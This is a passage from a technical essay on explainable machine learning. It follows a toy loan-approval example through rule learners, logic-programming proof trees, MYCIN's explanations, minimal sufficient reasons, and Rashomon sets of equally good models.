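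Differentiable systems, the family that includes ∂ILP, have improved too. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) tested its system on data generated from known rules, with between 5% and 45% of the labels flipped. The system averaged 71% to 75% accuracy depending on the rule, against 48% to 61% for its closest competitor. It recovered 9 of the 14 true rules. In the other five cases it produced different rules, and someone working with real data would not have the true rules to compare them with.

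Systems like ANDRE also raise the fidelity question again. During training, ANDRE assigns probabilities to including, negating or leaving out each predicate. After training, it applies a threshold to these probabilities to produce a readable rule. Sharifi and colleagues warn that borderline cases may be sensitive to the threshold. The extracted rule makes the decisions if the lender runs it, but it is a surrogate again if the lender runs the trained network because the network is a little more accurate.

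The third limit is background knowledge. Without the guarantors' incomes, for example, Fay's case would look like an error. Users also have to restrict the search. Metagol needs clause templates, and Popper's performance depends heavily on the limits they set in advance.

Language models can relax some of these restrictions. In *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed theories, and a Prolog program tested them against the examples and reported any errors so that the model could try again. All three models tested solved all 30 tasks in a standard benchmark, usually at the first attempt. They needed only a list of the predicates they could use, whereas Popper also needed limits on the number of clauses and variables. Popper solved the same 30 tasks much faster, averaging 82 seconds, while the language models averaged 334 or more.

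A language model might succeed by recognising words such as "parent", so Benterki and colleagues replaced the predicate names with meaningless labels and ran everything again. The models still solved all 30 tasks but needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many attempts. None of the tasks contained noise. In one task without negative examples, a model asked to shorten a correct theory produced a wrong one, which the Prolog test accepted.

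*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) goes further and trains a model on millions of artificial formulas, after which it can produce rules for a new subject without retraining. In both cases the neural network proposes the rules, but if the lender then runs only those rules, they determine the decision and are not a surrogate.

### Do readable models cost accuracy?

DARPA's worry that making models more explainable would reduce their accuracy is common. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025), reports that more accurate kinds of model are generally harder to explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this trade-off is largely a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as a lender's records. *Transparent AI* (2025) reports a later version of the argument,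 in which Rudin and colleagues hold that readable models can match or beat opaque ones in many high-stakes applications.

Small comparisons have given Rudin some support. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one covering 16 tasks in drug research, where decision trees and rule lists were only slightly less accurate than large combinations of models.

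*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, November 2026) reports a much broader test, comparing rule learners with boosted trees on 42 datasets. It also introduces a rule learner called FLARE. The scores below are average macro-F₁, which gives each class's F₁ equal weight, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Model | What there is to read | Macro-F₁ |
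|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | Nothing practical | 78.8 |
| FLARE, full version | Up to 960 weighted rules | 77.7 |
| FLARE, small version | About 33 weighted rules | 74.0 |
| Logistic regression | One weight per column | 73.7 |
| CART | One decision tree | 73.5 |
| RIPPER (1995) | A set of rules | 66.6 |

A rule learner came within about a point of the best boosted trees, but needed up to 960 rules. A version short enough to read lost nearly five points, and RIPPER lost twelve. The gaps were wider on a second benchmark of 38 tasks. The test didn't include any ILP systems, so it doesn't show how they would compare.

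FLARE's rules also work differently from the clauses of the loan theory. Each rule adds or subtracts points for an outcome, and the outcome with the most points wins. Conditions can be partly true. For example, a 27-year-old counts as "young" to a degree of 0.92, so the rule contributes 92% of its points. A decision therefore comes from a sum over many rules, and no single rule has to be enough for approval.

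Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez generated rules at random, learned only how many points each should carry, and got higher accuracy than with any published differentiable rule learner they tested. If randomly chosen conditions can do that well, finding a condition in an accurate model is weak evidence that it matters in the world. The model still uses the condition, so an accurate explanation of the decision should include it.

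Boosted trees are no longer always the most accurate models for tabular data. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial, and they make predictions for a new table without further training. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Their lead was largest when there were few records or few defaults. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar advantage across 49 datasets, with an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN against 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees.

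Tabular foundation models don't always beat boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on data about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer but lost by about three points on each of two intensive care datasets. Still, if a lender with few records compares a rule learner only with boosted trees, it may now underestimate how much accuracy it is giving up.

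Readable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets, and those designed to find especially short models took significantly longer to train. The extra time hardly matters to a lender that retrains once a year.

How much accuracy a lender would lose also depends on what it wants to predict. If its past decisions followed three clauses, a rule learner could reproduce them almost perfectly and boosted trees would have no advantage. An opaque model is more likely to do better at predicting repayment, which depends on illness, redundancy, divorce and much else that no short policy covers.

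Some researchers would accept an opaque model and explain it afterwards. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends this approach. Its opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, meaning that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time. A readable model that adds up one curve per column reached 0.900. A predictor built from the opaque model's explanations predicted almost as well as the model itself. The study concludes that an opaque model with explanations keeps the accuracy and loses little of what a readable model would have shown.

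That is a reasonable conclusion about averages, but the lender's surrogate still gave five applicants a false account of why they were refused. It could have done so even if it had been more accurate than the boosted trees. A lender that owes every refused applicant a true reason might prefer to lose 1.7 points of AUC.

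## Tracing one decision through the rules

When the lender runs the three clauses directly, every decision comes from a search for a proof, and a program can record and print that search. This is straightforward for an approval but harder for a refusal.

### Dev's approval

Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, starts from a query and works backwards to the facts. Dev has high income, no missed payments and no guarantor. For the query `approve(dev)`, the search goes like this:

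1. The program looks for a clause whose conclusion matches the query. The first clause matches if X is Dev, so the program now has to prove `guarantor(dev,Y)` and `high_income(Y)` for some Y.
2. No fact matches `guarantor(dev,Y)`. The program abandons the first clause and returns to the query, a step called backtracking.
3. The second clause also matches. It requires `high_income(dev)`, which is a fact, and `not arrears(dev)`.
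4. To deal with the `not`, the program tries to prove `arrears(dev)`. By the third clause, this requires at least two missed payments. The records show none, so the attempt fails.
5. Because `arrears(dev)` has no proof, `not arrears(dev)` succeeds, and so does the query.

A proof tree keeps only the steps that support the answer:

```
approve(dev)                      by the second clause
├── high_income(dev)              fact
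└── not arrears(dev)              no proof of arrears(dev)
    └── missed_payments(dev,0)    fact, and 0 is less than 2
```

Step 2 is absent because Dev's lack of a guarantor played no part in the approval. One way to record such a tree in Prolog is to run the clauses inside another program, called a meta-interpreter, that stores each successful step. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018) traces this method to textbooks.

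Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a process*, do something similar for theories learned by ILP, and let users explore the tree by asking questions. In their example, an ILP system has learned that plant-eating animals track down plants. A user who asks why Bobby the rabbit tracks down a dandelion is told that Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. The user can then ask why Bobby is a herbivore, and so on down to the stored facts, where they can see a picture instead. The system is a proof of concept and makes trees only for positive examples, so in the loan example Dev would get a tree but Ana would not.

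### Ana's refusal

The query `approve(ana)` fails on the first clause because Ana, like Dev, has no guarantor. It also fails on the second clause. `high_income(ana)` is a fact, but three missed payments are enough to prove `arrears(ana)`, so `not arrears(ana)` fails. There are no other clauses to try, so Prolog returns `false`. There is no proof tree to show because a proof tree records a successful proof.

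One solution is to work out what a proof of *refusal* would need. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, explain how their system, s(CASP), does this automatically. It first assumes that the clauses cover every way to get approved, which turns "if" into "if and only if":

approve(X) ↔ ∃Y [guarantor(X,Y) ∧ high_income(Y)] ∨ [high_income(X) ∧ ¬arrears(X)]

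Here ∃Y means "for some Y", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Negating both sides swaps "and" with "or", and "some" with "every" (∀):

¬approve(X) ↔ ∀Y [¬guarantor(X,Y) ∨ ¬high_income(Y)] ∧ [¬high_income(X) ∨ arrears(X)]

A refusal therefore needs an obstacle in each of the two `approve` clauses, and one obstacle per clause is enough. Ana's tree has two branches:

```
not approve(ana)
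├── first clause blocked:  no guarantor on record
└── second clause blocked: arrears(ana)
    └── missed_payments(ana,3)    fact, and 3 is at least 2
```

Cal's tree has the same first branch, but low income blocks the second clause.

s(CASP) looks for only one obstacle per clause, because one is enough. Arias and colleagues give the example of Peter, a short-sighted student. A program rules out laser surgery for anyone who is short of money or getting corrective lenses. Both apply to Peter, but the printed explanation mentions only the money. Likewise, an applicant with low income, three missed payments and no guarantor would read about the low income but not the missed payments. That person could find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused for a reason that already applied the first time. Arias and colleagues suggest an option to print every obstacle, though the search would take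 longer.

### When a record is missing

Negation as failure assumes that the records are complete, which is called the closed-world assumption. This works well for a train timetable, where if no train is listed at 9.05, there isn't one, but less well for loan records, which are less complete.

Suppose Dev has missed five payments, but the credit agency never sent the payment history. The program finds no record of missed payments, so it cannot prove `arrears(dev)` and approves the loan. An explanation saying that there is no evidence of arrears would be true, but a loan officer could easily take it to mean that someone had checked. Fay, by contrast, qualifies only through her guarantor, Gus, so if the lender loses the form that names him, the program refuses her for having no guarantor. Dev's missing record helps him because the rule contains a `not`, while Fay's hurts her because the rule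 requires a positive fact.

ASP (answer set programming), the kind of logic programming that s(CASP) uses, can fix this by letting a programmer write `-arrears(dev)`, which holds only if there is evidence for it, as well as `not arrears(dev)`. The lender could change the second clause to require `-arrears(X)` and add a rule that derives it only from a payment record showing at most one missed payment. An applicant with no payment record would then fail the second clause, and someone at the lender would have to find the record.

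By default, s(CASP) prints "there is no evidence that" for `not` and "it is not the case that" for the stronger kind of negation. But programmers can replace these phrases, and in an example from Arias and colleagues, the replacement hides the difference. Their program decides whether a man called Bob goes to the opera or stays at home, and a custom phrase turns "there is no evidence that" Bob is at home into "Bob does not stay at home". A lender who did this could tell an auditor that Dev is not in arrears when nobody had checked.

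### Tools that print the proof

An ASP program can have several solutions, called answer sets. Each is a set of statements that the rules support together. With the lender's records, the loan theory has only one answer set, which contains `approve(dev)` but not `approve(ana)`. Tools for explaining ASP differ in how they treat statements absent from an answer set.

For Ana, s(CASP)'s standard phrases would give roughly this:

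```
there is no evidence that 'approve' holds (for ana), because
    there is no evidence that 'guarantor' holds (for ana, and Y), and
    'high_income' holds (for ana), and
    'arrears' holds (for ana), because
        'missed_payments' holds (for ana, and 3), and
        3 is at least 2.
```

Ana's high income appears here only because the program checked it on the way to the arrears.

Arias and colleagues also tried s(CASP) on a program that uses nearly 80 pages of treatment rules to advise doctors about chronic heart failure. When it recommends a drug called an ACE inhibitor, the explanation gives the stage of the disease and a heart measurement. It also lists the dangers for which the program found no evidence, such as pregnancy. A doctor can then ask the patient about any that nobody has checked.

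The paper's tests measure speed. Producing explanations made the program at most 15% slower, and the query about ACE inhibitors took 0.35 seconds. A rival tool, xclingo, took almost two minutes, because the program had 1,024 answer sets that differed in unrelated treatments and xclingo went through all of them. The paper doesn't report whether doctors understood the explanations or found them useful.

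xclingo is the subject of Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz's *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (2020). The programmer attaches a sentence to each rule or fact that matters, and xclingo prints the sentences for the rules that applied, indented to show which supports which. Steps without a sentence disappear, so the programmer decides how much detail the user gets.

xclingo never includes a `not` in an explanation. For Dev, it would print that the lender approved the loan because of high income, and leave out the arrears check. For Ana, it would print nothing, since `approve(ana)` is not in the answer set. The lender could add a rule that refuses any applicant whom it does not approve, but xclingo would then explain that the lender refused Ana because she is an applicant.

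Cabalar and colleagues chose this design to keep explanations short. If a light has been off for 20 time steps, a full account of why it is still off would have to list every combination of actions that might have switched it on, which would be far too long. The design seems reasonable for the light, where the user just wants to know the last thing that changed. But Ana is asking why something did *not* happen, and Cabalar and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

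In a test of xclingo's speed on a block-stacking puzzle, the main difficulty was that explanations can multiply. If each of ten steps in a chain has two alternative sentences, the explanation has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions.

*XAI-LAW*, the January 2026 legal tool, applies a later version of xclingo to articles of the Italian Criminal Code that its developers translated into rules by hand. In one example, it outputs a short text tree in which Carlo is responsible for injuring Beatrice because he caused her a skin lesion and meant to harm her. It can also draw the reasoning as a graph, using a system called xASP. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, 2023) describes an improved version of xASP that explains why a statement is true or false, using as few assumptions as possible.

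One of the graphs concerns a man who pressed a woman's head to hold her still while he took her earrings. In the tool's encoding of Italian law, whether an act is robbery or snatch theft depends partly on how firmly the object was attached to the victim. *XAI-LAW* acknowledges that nobody can measure this objectively. For the earrings, the developers entered a 4, meaning tightly attached. The graph shows what followed from the 4 but not why they chose it, although this is the sort of choice a defence lawyer would dispute.

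On 30 test cases, the text explanations took an average of 0.078 seconds and the graphs 1.65 seconds. At these speeds, the tool is fast enough for a courtroom, but *XAI-LAW* reports no test in which judges or lawyers used the explanations.

*XAI-LAW* criticises s(CASP) because a search from a single query can return an answer even if the program as a whole contradicts itself. Arias and colleagues describe consistency checks that s(CASP) adds to each query, so the objection may not apply in every case. But contradictions do occur in law. One Italian court held that neck pain is an illness, and another held that it is merely pain. A program containing both rulings could give a flawless proof that the victim was ill, with no sign of the conflicting ruling. *XAI-LAW* adds an explicit warning when two such rules apply to the same case.

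In *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026) compare 15 ways of explaining answer set programs. Only one was designed to answer "why this rather than that?", the kind of question Miller thinks people usually ask. Eiter and colleagues also find a shortage of tools for people without technical training, and warn that explanations of large programs may involve too many rules for a reader to follow.

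Shortening the proof may help readers. In an experiment with human participants, *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) found that grouping irrelevant details improved understanding and removing them reduced mental effort.

An extreme example of a proof too long to follow comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers, after computers had checked every step (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is still an unfinished draft. Although this is a mathematical proof and not a learned theory, it shows that people can struggle to understand a result even when every step is traceable.

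### MYCIN and the reasons behind the rules

Researchers were building systems that could explain their reasoning long before these tools existed. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used hundreds of hand-written rules to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands, WHY and HOW, that doctors could use to question MYCIN.

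In one session, MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the category of the organism, listed three facts already established about it, and printed the rule it was trying to apply. A second WHY moved up a level and explained that MYCIN needed the category to identify the organism. To trace the reasoning in the other direction, the doctor typed HOW with the number of one of the listed facts. MYCIN then gave the rule it had used to infer that fact, or replied "You said so" if the doctor had supplied it.

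MYCIN also recorded which rules had succeeded and which condition had stopped each of the others. If a doctor asked why it had *not* reached some conclusion, it reported what had blocked the relevant rules, so in the 1970s it could already do more with this type of question than xclingo could in 2020. For Ana, it would report the first condition of the first clause and the second condition of the second, the same obstacles that s(CASP) finds.

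William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, later used its rules in GUIDON, a program for tutoring medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he describes his surprise at "how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student". The rules worked well for diagnosis but lacked much of what a student needed to know.

MYCIN's explanations left out the medical reasons for its rules. One rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this simple rule was so hard to understand. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained none of this, so a student who typed WHY would only get the rule back. A doctor who knows the reason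 can weigh discoloured teeth against a dangerous infection, rather than having to either obey the rule or ignore it.

The rules also left out the strategy behind a diagnosis. One rule checked whether the patient had meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial. Its author had chosen that order, but MYCIN had no record of why. The order of the rules was accidental, because MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. A student might have wondered why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, and the reason could be that one rule had a lower number. The loan theory could mislead in the same way. Its guarantor clause comes first, which might suggest that guarantors matter most to the lender, but the learner found that clause last.

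Even the purpose of a condition could be unclear. Some rules required a patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition had no medical significance in these rules. It only stopped MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. It looked like the other conditions, so a student could reasonably have mistaken it for a risk factor.

Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. Clancey then wrote a program that restated 40 rules about bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, the program's explanation was that alcoholism weakens a patient's defences and allows organisms from the mouth to reach the lungs. Clancey had to add medical knowledge that the rules did not contain.

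Clancey thought that making MYCIN reason about the course of the infection from the start could make it worse at diagnosis. Doctors can rarely confirm each step directly, such as the route that bacteria took through the body, and experts usually go straight from symptoms to likely causes. If he was right, the best rules for making a decision may differ from the best rules for explaining it, which counts against the claim that the rules are the explanation.

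### What the loan proof leaves out

People wrote MYCIN's rules, and if nobody could remember the reason for one, a doctor could look for a reason in the medical literature. The lender's arrears rule came instead from a search through six past cases, and Ana's proof contains nothing about that search.

The proof does not show why the learner chose this theory over others that fit the same records. For a high earner with exactly two missed payments and no guarantor, this theory gives a complete proof of refusal, but a theory with the cut-off at three missed payments gives an equally complete proof of approval. Neither proof would show that the records don't determine which cut-off is right.

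It also doesn't show which cases shaped the rules. Ana is one of the six, and the only one with more than one missed payment. Without her record, the learner would have approved everyone with high income and produced no arrears rule. So if Ana applies again, the lender will refuse her under a rule that exists only because it refused her before. If the first refusal was a clerical error, the rule will repeat that error for similar applicants. The lender could guard against this by storing, with each clause, the cases that led to it.

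*XAI-LAW* can learn rules from past judgments, such as a rule that a slap counts as harm to the victim, and it marks any conclusion that relies on them. Italian judges can consider earlier judgments but are not bound by them, so they need to know whether a conclusion comes from the criminal code or from another court.

Finally, the proof does not distinguish causes from correlates. MYCIN's rules all had the same if-then form, but Clancey sorted them by their kind of justification. Some stated definitions or common knowledge, others identified organisms by their properties, and others described causes. Among the causal rules, some rested on a well-understood mechanism and others on a correlation that nobody could explain.

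Ana's arrears cause the refusal because the program applies the arrears rule, but this doesn't show whether missed payments make her less likely to repay the loan. She may have missed them because she was short of money, or because her bank mishandled a direct debit three times. The proof would be the same in both cases, and every step would be correct.

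## Whether the rule that applied is the reason for the decision

A proof can be correct at every step and still include facts that made no difference to the outcome. This happens with Cal, who has low income, no missed payments and no guarantor. In the rule list version of the loan theory, Cal's application reaches the last line, "else, refuse", which has no conditions and so gives no reason by itself.

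The lender could give as its reason everything the system checked before refusing Cal: no guarantor, no arrears and low income. All three are true, but the lender refuses people with low income and no guarantor whether or not they are in arrears, so "no arrears" is redundant. It is also misleading, because Cal might conclude that paying on time had counted against the application.

### Minimal sufficient reasons and minimal changes

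*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the standard definitions of a reason that excludes such extras. Here v stands for the facts about an applicant and κ(v) for the system's decision. As in the rule list, "has a guarantor with high income" counts as a single fact.

- A set S of facts is **sufficient** if κ(x) = κ(v) for every possible applicant x who matches v on all the facts in S.
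- A set C of facts is **enough to change the decision** if κ(x) ≠ κ(v) for at least one possible applicant x who matches v on all the facts outside C.

A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set of facts that stops being sufficient if we remove any fact from it. Similarly, a minimal change is a set of facts whose alteration is enough to change the decision, but which stops being enough if we remove any fact from the set. Much of the literature calls these abductive and contrastive explanations, respectively.

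Cal's low income and lack of a guarantor are together sufficient for refusal, because the lender refuses such applicants with or without arrears. Neither fact is sufficient alone. No other pair of facts about Cal is sufficient either, because an applicant with no guarantor and no arrears could qualify with a high income, and one with low income and no arrears could qualify with a guarantor. Cal therefore has exactly one minimal sufficient reason. Either of two minimal changes would reverse the decision, getting a guarantor or getting a high income.

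Each minimal change here shares a fact with the minimal reason. This is always true, and *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the stronger result that the minimal reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a fact with every minimal change, and vice versa. If a reason and a change had no fact in common, we could make the change while holding the reason fixed, and the decision would have to both change and stay the same. Conversely, suppose a set shares a fact with every minimal change but is not sufficient. Then some applicant matches on that set but gets a different decision. The facts on which this applicant differs must contain a minimal change that shares nothing with the set, which contradicts the assumption.

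The result is more useful when there are several reasons. Suppose Jan has a low income, three missed payments and no guarantor. Jan's minimal reasons are "no guarantor, arrears" and "no guarantor, low income". The minimal changes are to get a guarantor, or to clear the arrears and get a high income. A program that has found all the minimal changes can work out all the minimal reasons from them, and vice versa.

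It also follows that a fact belongs to some minimal reason if and only if it belongs to some minimal change, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. Arrears belongs to neither in Cal's case. But it becomes relevant again if Cal's income rises. A minimal change makes a different decision possible without guaranteeing it, and a Cal who earned more but had also missed two payments would still get a refusal. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of explanation, which gives the facts that must change together with any that must stay as they are. One of Cal's would be "high income, provided you stay out of arrears". (Whether Cal can do anything about income is a separate question.)

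The basic definition is too strict about numbers because it fixes each fact at its exact value. Ana's reason would be "no guarantor and exactly three missed payments". *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) allows a reason to include a range of values, which would give Ana the more useful "at least two missed payments".

### The case against reading reasons off the rules

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) use these definitions to argue that models widely regarded as interpretable still need explaining. They call a model comprehensible only if a person can find a minimal sufficient reason for a decision by reading the model, without help from a program. They conclude that decision trees, rule lists and rule sets fail this test.

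In a decision tree, the conditions on an applicant's branch are always sufficient for the decision, but some may be redundant. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that sometimes no tree can avoid this redundancy. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of ten conditions. Whichever condition the tree tests first, a "yes" leads to approval and a "no" leaves the same problem with nine conditions. An applicant who meets only the last condition tested goes through ten tests, although that condition alone is enough for approval. A set of ten one-condition rules would avoid the redundancy, since the rule that applied would be the whole reason for the approval.

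Rule lists have a different weakness. The rule that applied may not be sufficient for the decision, because the decision also depends on the earlier rules. *No silver bullet* describes a method that a person could follow by hand. The method starts with the conditions of the rule that applied. Then, for each earlier rule with a different outcome, it adds the first condition that the applicant did not meet.

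The method works for Cal. The last line has no conditions, the first adds "no guarantor" and the third adds "low income". The arrears line adds nothing because it also leads to refusal. A careful reader of this four-line list can therefore find Cal's minimal reason, "no guarantor" and "low income", without a program.

Reasons are harder to work out from longer lists. Suppose the lender adds a rule, just before the one about high income, that approves high earners who already bank with it. If Dev is a customer, the method gives the reason "high income, existing customer, not in arrears". But the next rule would have approved Dev anyway, so being a customer made no difference. To notice this, the reader has to check the rules after the one that applied as well as those before it. *No silver bullet* conjectures that any method of working out reasons by hand will give redundant ones on some lists.

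### How common the redundancy is

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets using two tools, IAI, which is designed to produce readable trees, and the older ITI. On average, 32.1% of the branches in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained at least one unnecessary fact. The averages conceal big differences between datasets, as these results for IAI show:

| Dataset | Branches | Redundant branches | Possible cases they cover | Unnecessary facts in a redundant branch (average) |
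|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ratings | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| German credit | 13 | 38% | 10% | 29% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 39 | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | 0% | – |

With the lending tree, four out of five possible applicants would read at least one condition that did not affect their result. (Each possible applicant is a combination of facts, so the share of real applicants could be quite different.) With the German credit tree, only one in ten would read such a condition.

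Deep trees can have much more redundancy. On thyroid data, one branch had a length of 40, but its minimal reasons contained only five or six facts. Izza and colleagues also list 24 trees with redundant branches, taken from examples in textbooks and papers, so the problem is not limited to one or two tools.

*No silver bullet* measures redundancy as the share of facts that a program can remove from the explanation a person would read off the model. On the worst dataset for each kind of model, it reports average redundancy of about 60% for IAI's trees and 50% for rule lists. On many datasets, at least some cases had no redundancy.

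Both studies equate interpretability with short explanations, and neither tests its explanations on readers. *No silver bullet* says that most people could not find the minimal reason in its examples. That is plausible for the harder examples, but the paper doesn't report asking anyone to try.

### Which reasons are hard to compute

A program can find a minimal reason for a decision tree's decision by starting with all the facts on the applicant's branch and removing them one at a time. If the remaining facts allow a different outcome, the program puts the removed fact back. Each check only requires going through the tree's branches, so this is quick even for large trees.

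In a rule list, a rule applies only if every earlier rule fails, and a rule with three conditions can fail because of any one of them. If 20 earlier rules have three conditions each, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) ways to pick one failed condition per rule. Algorithms can avoid trying most of these combinations, but no known algorithm is fast on every list.

In the table, "Easy" means that the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

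| Task | Decision tree | Rule list or rule set |
|---|---|---|
| Find one minimal sufficient reason | Easy | Hard |
| Find the sufficient reason with the fewest facts | Hard | Hard |
| Find one minimal change | Easy | Hard |
| Find all minimal changes | Easy | Hard |

The second row differs from the first because an applicant can have several minimal reasons of different lengths. The last row's result for trees is from *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021). For rule lists, *No silver bullet* proves that even deciding whether any change at all would reverse a decision is hard.

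Short if-then rules are harder to explain than trees. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) examines which features of a model cause this difficulty. Keeping the number of rules small removes it, but keeping each rule short does not. This result is more encouraging for the loan theory than for a census model with hundreds of rules.

These results describe the worst case, and real lists seem to be easier. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) translated 360 learned lists into logical formulas and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The lists came from 72 datasets and had between 6 and 2,055 rules. Within half an hour per list, the program found every minimal reason and every minimal change for every case in the data. The changes averaged at most 2.8 facts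 on any dataset, while the reasons averaged up to 15.8, so a person could probably take in the changes more easily than the reasons.

### Whether minimal reasons are better explanations

The practical objection to trees and rule lists is fairly weak because programs can remove redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to do this for one of IAI's trees, which had taken an average of 70 seconds to train. *No silver bullet* presents this as a good reason to keep using such models. But the lender would then be giving Cal the output of a second program, and a self-explanatory system is supposed to need nothing added afterwards.

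Shorter theories also tend to have less redundancy. On the same data about reoffending, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports that 28% of branches were redundant in a tree with 53 branches, and 53% in a tree with 306. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out the newest methods for learning short rule lists because the couple of rules these methods produce were too simple to be of interest. That was sensible for a test of speed, but we can learn little from their results about the lists that are easiest to read.

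Even short rules can contain unnecessary conditions, though. Izza and colleagues examined a decision tree for the COMPAS data, made by a tool that searches for the best small tree, and found that in three of its five branches, a third of the conditions were unnecessary. A reader might spot one unnecessary condition out of three, but would first have to suspect that it was there.

A more basic objection is that the minimal reason may not be the informative one. The definition depends only on which applicants the lender approves, not on how the system reaches its decisions. For example, "no guarantor, low income" is a minimal sufficient reason for refusing Jan, but the rule list stops at the arrears line and never checks Jan's income.

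Izza and colleagues give a similar example, in which a minimal reason consists of two facts that offer "little insight" into the branch that the case followed. They therefore look for reasons only among the facts on the branch. Jan's reason would then be "no guarantor, arrears". This fits the rules for US lenders, who must tell refused applicants the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states that the reasons given by a credit scoring system must "relate only to those factors actually scored". A lender using the rule list could hardly cite an income it had not looked at. But Jan would then not learn about one of the obstacles to a loan, which can also happen with s(CASP)'s explanations.

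Redundant facts can be useful too. A loan officer who sees "no arrears" in Cal's file learns that the system checked for arrears and that a higher income would be enough. If Ana compares herself with Dev, who has no guarantor either, the minimal change "clear the arrears" is a better answer than her minimal reason.

### Equally good theories with different reasons

Removing every redundant condition from a theory cannot show whether another theory would have given a different reason. Suppose the lender's six past cases also recorded who had recently changed jobs, and only Ana had. A theory that approves high earners unless they have recently changed jobs, and anyone with a high-income guarantor, would match all six decisions, as the original theory does. Both theories refuse Ana, the original because of her arrears and the other because of her new job.

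The set of theories that do about equally well on the same data is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(h) is a theory's error on the data, often with a penalty for size, and h* is the best theory available, then

Rashomon set = {h : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

where ε is a small tolerance that the researcher chooses. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, and introduces the first method for listing every such tree on real datasets. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) does the same for short rule lists.

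*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes several ways in which members of the set can differ. They might make different decisions about the same person, give different explanations, or treat groups of people more or less fairly. Ana's two theories produce the same decision with different explanations. They would produce different decisions for a high earner with no missed payments, no guarantor and a new job.

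*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found differences of this kind in real data. It fitted small decision trees to the decisions of individual judges and compared the good trees for each one. For one judge, the sampled trees mostly used similar facts. For another, one good tree used the person's age, while a second left age out and used whether the person had a medical condition. An explanation of that judge's decisions based on either tree could therefore give a reason that was missing from the other. The good trees differed in this way for many judges, so the study also measured how important each fact was for a judge in general.

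These trees are only surrogates for the judges. If the lender runs the loan theory with the arrears rule, then arrears are why the system refused Ana. The other theory doesn't make that explanation false, but it weakens the lender's answer if Ana asks why arrears should count and a new job should not, because the six cases support both rules equally.

More data would help separate those two theories but would probably not leave just one. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) cites work showing that some multiplicity is inevitable when learning from finite data. Having several theories to choose from can be an advantage. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) searched the near-optimal rule sets for COMPAS to find fair ones, and a lender could do the same before choosing a theory.

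Applicants might use the other theories to challenge a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that if several models are equally justified, their predictions are too, so conflicting predictions can be grounds for contesting a result. A high earner with exactly two missed payments and no guarantor would have a good case, because the records do not settle the cut-off for arrears. This applicant would not learn from an ordinary explanation, even a minimal one, that the second theory existed.

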